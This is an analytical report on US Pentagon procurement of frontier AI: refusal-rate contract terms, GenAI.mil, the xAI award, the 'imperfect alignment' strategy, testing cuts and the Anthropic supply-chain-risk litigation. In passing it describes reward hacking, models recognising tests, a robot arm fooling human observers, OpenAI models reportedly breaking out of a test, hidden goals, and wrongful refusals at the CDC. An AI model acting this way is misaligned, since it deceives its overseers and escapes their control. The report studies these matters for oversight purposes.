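Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, includes an unredacted request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. Biddle had reason to doubt this, because The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept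 had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

Whether OpenAI accepted the language therefore remains in dispute. That the Pentagon asked for it does not, because OpenAI's own denial depends on it.

The request makes sense from a soldier's point of view. Developers train commercial models to be wary of questions about explosives, nerve agents or breaking into computers, which are routine subjects for a bomb-disposal team, a chemical-defense officer or a cyber unit. A model that declines to help them does not serve its purpose. It may also be unpredictable, answering a question in one wording and refusing it in another, which makes it hard to plan around.

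The developer may see the same refusal as a safeguard that worked. The company can't supervise each use, so it trains the model to decline some requests, either because they would cause harm or because the model isn't reliable enough at the task. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentator's account that draws partly on unnamed sources, reported that Claude Gov could still refuse requests and that separate monitoring programs could also block them. The court in California later found that the monitor could only record a score. If so, the model's refusals are Anthropic's only safeguard that can stop a request as it comes in. OpenAI likewise cites its control over its "safety stack", its name for its layers of safeguards, as a reason to think its limits on military use will hold.

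A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests should be declined because they are unlawful or beyond the model's abilities. A model that declines exactly those 20 has a refusal rate of 2 percent, and so does one that declines 20 legitimate requests and helps with all the bad ones. A third model that declines nothing would fully satisfy a contract that asks for the lowest possible rate. To tell the three apart, the Pentagon would need to count wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately. It may have done so in the heavily redacted text around that requirement.

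Even a good pair of numbers would help very little in assessing loss of control. They measure whether a model agrees to do a task, and most of the worrying behavior happens after it has agreed. A model can use somebody else's password to finish a job, or pursue some goal of its own while doing what people ask, without ever refusing a task, so its operators would have no refusals to alert them.

A badly drafted target could also do some harm. An agent that reaches a locked database should often stop and ask for permission. Somebody counting incomplete tasks might record that as a refusal, and a developer trying to reduce the count would then train the model to continue without permission.

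One counterargument is that a model that refuses a lawful order is itself out of its operator's control. A commander might reasonably prefer a model that always obeys and leaves legal and moral judgment to people. But a refusal is at least easy to see, and the commander can rephrase the request, use another tool or do the job by hand.

### GenAI.mil and everyday use

The prototype agreements were about agents for particular missions, but most people in the department encountered these companies' models through a website, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. The site had 80,000 users at the start and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The total was almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).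 By late September, a senior official was reporting more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These figures can't be compared directly because Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, while Graham's number covers a week. The growth is still remarkable for an organization with about 3 million military and civilian staff.

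ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as part of a push to bring AI deeper into everyday military work. OpenAI had announced in February that it would join. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" condition, which would stop it from setting its own limits for moral or technical reasons.

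The gap of more than six months between announcement and launch suggests that the Pentagon did some preparation before deploying the new models. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval for unclassified work followed months of security testing. Such testing is useful, but nothing public shows whether the testers also looked for deception or attempts to get around restrictions.

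With 2 million people using the models, the Pentagon should be able to learn more about their faults than almost any outside evaluator. But someone has to collect and study the odd cases, and the obvious office for this, CDAO's Responsible AI Division, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That figure comes from a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. CDAO officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

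GAO also found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across the Pentagon, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO signed all four agreements during that gap. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems in those months that closer collaboration could have eased.

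Thin staffing and a reorganization explain the lapse in oversight better than the Pentagon's reliance on these products does, because the council stopped meeting months before the first award and resumed soon after the last one. The growth of GenAI.mil may have made the staff shortage matter more, since a handful of people now had far more use to track.

In September 2026, when several of the Pentagon's own suppliers were calling for slower AI development, the Pentagon's top AI officer, who heads the office that runs GenAI.mil, publicly argued against a slowdown. Graham reported him as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is weak evidence that buying models shaped his view, because many people who have never bought one hold the same view out of concern about competition with China.

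### The xAI award

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted praise of Adolf Hitler and other antisemitic material on X, where it answers users publicly. CDAO announced xAI's award six days later.

Khlaaf explained in DefenseScoop that the Grok team had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, to push the model toward a certain view. The model was responding to its developer's change, so this was not a loss of control in the usual sense. But the incident was public evidence that xAI could alter its product's behavior overnight with ugly results, and it came when the Pentagon was well placed to ask questions.

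Within days, a group of House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the department had independently audited Grok since the incident and verified that Musk could not alter the government version's answers. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked what xAI would do under the contract, whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the government, and who would be responsible for any failures. She requested answers by September 24. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025) quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI deal "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren wrote again in March 2026 about Grok's access to classified systems and asked for a copy of the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI’s Grok Poses Serious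 Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026).

No reply to these letters appears to be public. The closest thing to one is an email that a defense official sent to DefenseScoop soon after the awards, when asked how CDAO had vetted all four companies' models. The official wrote that the department would "assess both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official did not mention any test that CDAO had run before choosing the companies, and declined to elaborate.

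Shanahan called this a missed opportunity. He thought CDAO should have committed to working with the companies on test and evaluation, which means checking that a system works, is secure and behaves as required. He was happy for people to experiment with the models, but he thought the Pentagon needed real confidence in them before using them in operations. That confidence, he thought, had to come from the government's own tests as well as the companies'.

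Khlaaf took a stricter view, arguing that proper testing takes much longer than these awards had allowed and that the Pentagon had just halved the office that oversees operational testing. She also argued that experiments can do harm. For example, if the Pentagon trains a model further on sensitive data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers.

The two disagree about when the testing has to happen, and the Pentagon's position on this is stronger than its email suggested. A prototype agreement exists so that an agency can find out whether something works, so demanding the findings beforehand would be odd. Six days was also very little time to reconsider a deal that must already have been close to signing. But the Pentagon could easily have said which tests Grok would have to pass before anyone relied on it, and later whether it had passed them.

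Grok reached GenAI.mil in August 2026, more than a year after the award. The department may have tested it thoroughly in the meantime, but it has not published any results. The House members' question about who can change Grok's answers also matters, because a new system prompt could invalidate any earlier test results. The public has court evidence that Anthropic cannot alter Claude after delivery, but seems to have no comparable record for Grok.

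## The January 2026 strategy and its argument about imperfect alignment

On January 12, 2026, Hegseth announced at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas that Grok would join GenAI.mil "later this month", according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok did not join until the end of August. Hegseth made the announcement while presenting an AI strategy that he had signed three days earlier and that focused mainly on speed. In the memorandum, released by the Department of War (2026) as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

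If the strategy uses "alignment" in its usual technical sense, the head of the Pentagon weighed something close to loss-of-control risk and accepted it.

### What Hegseth ordered

The strategy has seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who answers for the results. Three are about fighting. Swarm Forge has elite units and technology companies try out new tactics together, Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Agent Network develops agents for managing battles, up to and including "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The other two are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, which is developing a playbook for agents that do office work.

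The project leaders must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. They had six months to get the system's intended users to give a first demonstration. CDAO ranks the projects, and many others across the department, by "speed and impact". It also measures how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on measured use and mission impact.

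In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, objected that the Pentagon was measuring success "not by reliability or performance" but by the rate of adoption. This is a little unfair, because a model that keeps making mistakes should score badly on mission impact. But use is far easier to count. Somebody would have to check an intelligence report to find out whether an agent had improved it, while an official could report that GenAI.mil had passed 800,000 unique users by January 9, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* records.

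Hegseth also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Grok's seven-month delay suggests that the department could not or would not always work at that pace.

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting and security authorizations. In his speech he called such barriers "operational risks".

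The board cannot waive requirements set by Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI, according to *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The act also required the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. The board can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but it is unclear how often it has done so.

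### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. His reason was that the department must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. But Hegseth did not rescind the Pentagon's long-stated preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, so the department can still restrict itself.

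There is a good democratic argument for the "any lawful use" clause. Voters can remove a president who orders a lawful but terrible operation, but they have no such power over a software company. However, a usage policy contains engineering warnings as well as moral objections, and models do many lawful jobs badly. The clause removes both kinds of limit from the contract, so the engineering warnings have to reach users some other way, such as through a test report.

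In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written to advise contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight predicted tension with vendors' safety guardrails and suggested that companies might need a separate product for the military. Anthropic refused the clause. In June 2026 President Trump went further and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

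### The argument and its key word

Hegseth's case for speed takes up a few sentences. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future.
2. The side that fields and improves its systems faster will win the race.
3. Waiting for better-aligned models, or for proof that a model is aligned, slows fielding down.
4. Falling behind would do more harm than fielding imperfectly aligned models.
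5. The department should therefore field models without waiting.

He leaves the third premise unstated. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, for which he offers no figures or examples. The fourth premise is also very broad, since the same comparison would have to hold for a chatbot that drafts a clerk's emails and for an agent in the kill chain, where a mistake could kill people.

Hegseth never defines "alignment", and two possible readings of his sentence about it fit poorly with his other statements. One is that he means ideology. The Chief Digital and AI Office's online lexicon could suggest this, since it defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values" and files the term under ethics and governance. But Hegseth bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" on the next page of the memorandum, so on this reading he would be tolerating a fault he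 forbids. The other reading is that he means obedience to users. But he said in his speech that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which does not sound like accepting imperfect obedience for the sake of speed.

CNAS takes "alignment" in its technical sense of ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. This fits Hegseth's sentence well, since checking for alignment takes time and skipping the check is risky. But managers often use the word to mean getting every office to agree before anyone acts, and the sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. The technical sense is still more likely, but not by a wide margin.

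His orders matter more than the word. The unclassified text requires monthly measures of speed and, within 90 days, benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" (its freedom from ideological slant). It does not require any measure of whether a model stays under its operators' control.

### Estimating both risks

Developers usually face a choice about whether to test for another week, not a choice between speed and perfect alignment. Suppose another week of testing has a probability p of catching a serious fault that would otherwise cause harm H, and the delay causes a loss D. The extra week is worthwhile if p × H is greater than D. With a 1 percent chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm, the week prevents 10 units on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss of 5 units but not if it causes a loss of 50.

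Rough estimates would be enough, but the department has to get its estimates of p and H largely from people who test models and study their failures. The new speed measures don't provide D, because they record how long a delay lasted, not how much it harmed anyone in the field. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* makes the fair point that supporters and opponents of military AI both make claims that need more evidence.

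Hegseth's comparison also treats a model's failure as a loss that the United States can accept in exchange for an advantage over its rivals. That works for an agent that sends fuel to the wrong base, but other failures would harm people who had no part in the decision. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that misalignment in systems that advise commanders could lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation, even with a human formally in control. Escalation could hurt both sides. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and the victim was an outside company, Hugging Face.

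A rival that sees the Pentagon skipping tests may skip its own. The United States would then face more danger from both the rival's models and its own, and its lead would be no bigger.

### The case for moving fast

Hegseth could have made a much better case for his position, because delay does real harm in a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System sped up targeting in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Maven has relied mainly on older AI that recognizes objects in images, and added frontier models only recently, so the figure doesn't show what a frontier model contributes. But finding a missile launcher an hour sooner may save the people it was aimed at.

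Waiting can also leave people with a worse-behaved model. CNAS notes that some OpenAI and Anthropic releases were more capable than their predecessors and misbehaved less. But OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were also major advances, and both had a pronounced tendency toward reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task properly. Buyers therefore have to check how the newest model behaves rather than assume it is the safest or the most dangerous.

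Laboratory tests miss some faults. According to the Brennan Center, autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine turned out to be error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. Laboratory tests of AI models may also be getting less informative, because models increasingly recognize them. CNAS reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model.

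All of this is a good reason to field models early and watch them closely, but a weaker reason to treat testing as an obstacle. An operator can see a jammed drone fail, but some faults look like success. CNAS describes a robot arm that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people watching thought it had succeeded. Soldiers who see only an agent's finished work could make the same mistake. The 30-day target increases this risk, because a new model may reach many people before its first users have had time to find its faults.

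One of CNAS's recommendations would avoid some of these problems. Agencies would run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, with the same access to email or code that the real model would have, to see whether their safeguards catch the team. The exercises don't depend on the model misbehaving during a test, and an agency could run them while people were already using the model for low-risk work.

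### The cut to operational testing

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, is the Pentagon's main independent check on whether weapons work. The military services run operational tests, and DOT&E oversees them. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, these tests examine whether a weapon will be useful in combat, "not just whether it meets technical specifications".

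In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

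The office has since regained some of its positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorized civilian positions by area. Selected figures appear below, with totals summed across all areas.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
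| All civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team, whose skills are probably the most relevant to AI agents, is nearly back to its old size. The office as a whole has about half of its former civilian positions. (Published counts of the starting point differ. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren in August 2026, which also cites GAO, puts it at 126.)

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, or programs in areas they didn't know well. They also said that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. When work stopped on a support contract, the staff lost access to test data for about two months.

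Former defense officials disagreed about the harm. Some told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cut might speed up fielding but would put independent oversight at risk. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. Congress has since told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to the August letter, the department had still not justified the cut, and the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

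The letter also mentions an earlier GAO report, from December 2025, that partly supports Hegseth. GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies often failed to follow leading practices for rapid, repeated testing. But one of those practices is to involve testers early, which is difficult with fewer testers.

The office's job is to oversee weapons programs, so it is unclear how much of its work would have covered commercial AI models. The cut is better evidence of Hegseth's priorities. It came before the Pentagon's first agreement with any of the four developers, so reliance on their products cannot explain it. He gave speed as a reason for the cut and made the same argument about AI in January, which suggests he was impatient with testing in general, for reasons that had little to do with any one supplier.

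### Do national-security arguments lower the bar for safety?

Nine months before the memorandum, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argued that talk of an arms race leads governments to accept dangers they would otherwise reject.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr separated the question of how large a risk is, which experts can estimate, from the question of how much risk is acceptable, which a democratic society has to decide. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. He proposed this limit during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should excuse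 the government from setting limits for AI.

They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have filled the gap by deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they call the result "safety revisionism". One example is the term "safety case". In engineering, it means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular setting, and it has to meet a limit set in advance. One common scale limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed, from 1 to 10 percent of the time at the loosest level to 0.001 to 0.01 percent at the strictest. AI developers have borrowed the term for claims with no number and no particular job specified, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe".

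Hegseth's memorandum fits their prediction fairly well, since he accepted imperfect alignment because of a race and set no limit on how imperfect it could be. It fits their account of who is responsible less well. They put much of the blame on technologists who promote speculative existential risks, but Hegseth did not mention such risks and was trying to take decisions away from the companies. An elected president had also appointed him, although nobody held a public debate about how much risk to accept.

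CNAS's account of misalignment suggests a problem with the remedy Khlaaf and Myers West prefer. A misaligned model may pass every test because its wrong objective happens to produce the right answers under test conditions. A failure rate measured in those conditions could be badly wrong in the field, however strict the limit. The safety case they want therefore requires some of the research on deception and evaluation awareness that they would call speculative.

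They also refuse to use human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That position is hard to maintain in a war. If, hypothetically, tired analysts misidentified one target in 50 and a model misidentified one in 200, rejecting the model for missing a fixed limit would lead to more deaths. But the model's errors, unlike the analysts', might come all at once from a single cause. A commander would need to know that before choosing the model over the analysts, and an average error rate wouldn't reveal it.

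## The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The Pentagon has not formally declared any other frontier AI developer a supply-chain risk.

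Hegseth acted on the danger that Anthropic could limit what the military did with Claude. The risk that Claude might escape its operators' control played no visible part in the decision. So although the Pentagon was relying on Claude at the time, the case is weaker evidence than it might seem that a customer can still judge its supplier harshly.

### From a contract dispute to an ultimatum

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

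Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might do. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A model going further than its operator wants is closer to loss of control than anything else in the dispute.

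Anthropic also had moral reasons, telling the court that giving up the two limits would contradict its "deeply held values". An official reading the emails could therefore have taken the limits as engineering advice, a political position, or both.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no other vendor had raised them. He did not call the model unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

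These threats seem to contradict each other, since a government does not usually force a dangerous supplier to keep supplying. They make more sense if Hegseth saw nothing wrong with Claude and objected only to Anthropic's terms.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to order this boycott.

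### Two definitions of the same term

Hegseth used two statutes that define supply-chain risk differently. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that the global trade in information technology had left the Pentagon open to attack. The other is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Quotations from that act below come from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

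| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Covered information-technology products |
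| Who can exclude the supplier | The secretary of defense | Executive agencies generally |
| Result for Anthropic | A district court struck down the designation | An appeals court upheld the designation |

A company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a weapons system. But it is certainly a "person", and a developer does shape how its model behaves. The central legal question became whether shaping a model's behavior counts as manipulating the model.

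Both statutes also required Hegseth to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Under the 2018 act, he also declared an urgent national security interest and acted before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

### Michael's memorandum

The government's reasons are in a four-page memorandum that Michael dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic when he wrote it. The Pentagon's rules for section 3252 call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael later said that his office had taken over this work for AI after reorganizations in 2025, but the department had not amended the rules.

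His most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Nothing in the government's record explained how, and Anthropic cannot access a deployed copy of Claude. The government's position soon changed. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

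Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This was a mistake, because the deployed model does not take in new data from Anthropic. A real problem with a similar name occurs when the world changes and the model does not. For example, a model that learned to recognize last year's enemy equipment may misidentify this year's. This would affect a model from any company, even if the vendor was not hostile.

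Michael's third technical claim was the most plausible. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Developers do shape models in ways a buyer cannot fully inspect. But he did not mention the Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model or explain why they would miss such a flaw. He later referred to an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government never claimed that it had found any tampering.

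The Pentagon probably knew its own tests better than anyone else, yet it offered no evidence that they were weak. It may have had none, or it may have been reluctant to cast doubt on tests it was using to approve other companies' models.

The rest of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this claim to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A general would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, but the court found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations.

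Finally, Michael accused Anthropic of behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and of questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. The court described the private negotiations as respectful throughout. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

Michael described the risk as growing in stages, first when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it asked for the approval role, and again when it went to the press. Claude did not become more dangerous at any of these stages, and an evaluator who had tested it in January could have repeated the tests in March and expected much the same results.

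### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter.

Lin first found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its public statements among his reasons for distrusting it. The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had rejected the clause without commenting publicly. Lin rejected this argument. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had praised Claude and given the company a security clearance. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute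 became public.

She also used one of the government's arguments against it. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, so Anthropic's refusal to sign does not explain the designation very well.

Second, she found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work. The reason was partly practical, since Michael had misunderstood how much access Anthropic had to a deployed model and the company could have corrected him in a letter.

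Lin then found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read it as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and saw no reason to think that a company that argued openly about its contract would turn to sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but neither the record nor his six notices to congressional committees discussed any. She concluded that his stated reasons were probably a pretext.

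After the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin thought many software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. In her view, Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it would not sign.

The judge canceled the designation under section 3252 and barred the government from enforcing it, but she did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She rejected the company's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

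Lin's ruling is weaker evidence of Claude's safety than it might seem, because a judge has to accept evidence that nobody rebuts, including Anthropic's account of the Pentagon's tests. To find out whether those tests would catch a subtle fault, an engineer would still have to plant one and run them.

### The appeals court's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 act separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" and thought the likely harm to Anthropic was mainly financial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

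Two of the three judges who heard argument on May 19 were worried about the technology itself. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

On September 25, these two judges upheld the designation in an opinion by Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had by then given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority did not think the claim was necessary to uphold the designation. Anthropic had acknowledged that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent some tasks. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate,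 or control", and training a model to decline a task fits that reading.

On the majority's view, motive did not matter because the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic didn't have one.

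The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favor because the case concerned national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at an agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

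The refusals and the military operation are both weaker evidence than they sound. The refusals Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had helped to fix them. On the military operation, the record before Lin showed only an executive's question to a contractor, and Anthropic had not tried to stop anything. Still, the refusals did happen, and a court that asks only whether a fear was reasonable does not need much evidence.

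On the other issues, the majority disagreed with Lin almost point by point. It found that Anthropic's chance to object after the designation was enough. It thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. It saw no link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term.

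The sequence of events gives each court some support. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, before Amodei's public refusal. He made it conditional on the clause and did not demand that Anthropic stop talking. That fits the appeals court's account. But when he and Trump carried out the threat, they wrote largely about arrogance, ideology and betrayal, and went much further than any contract dispute required. It is plausible that the contract started the dispute and that anger at Anthropic's public stance made the punishment harsher.

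Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She argued that, under the usual rules for reading such lists, the phrase should cover only other deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

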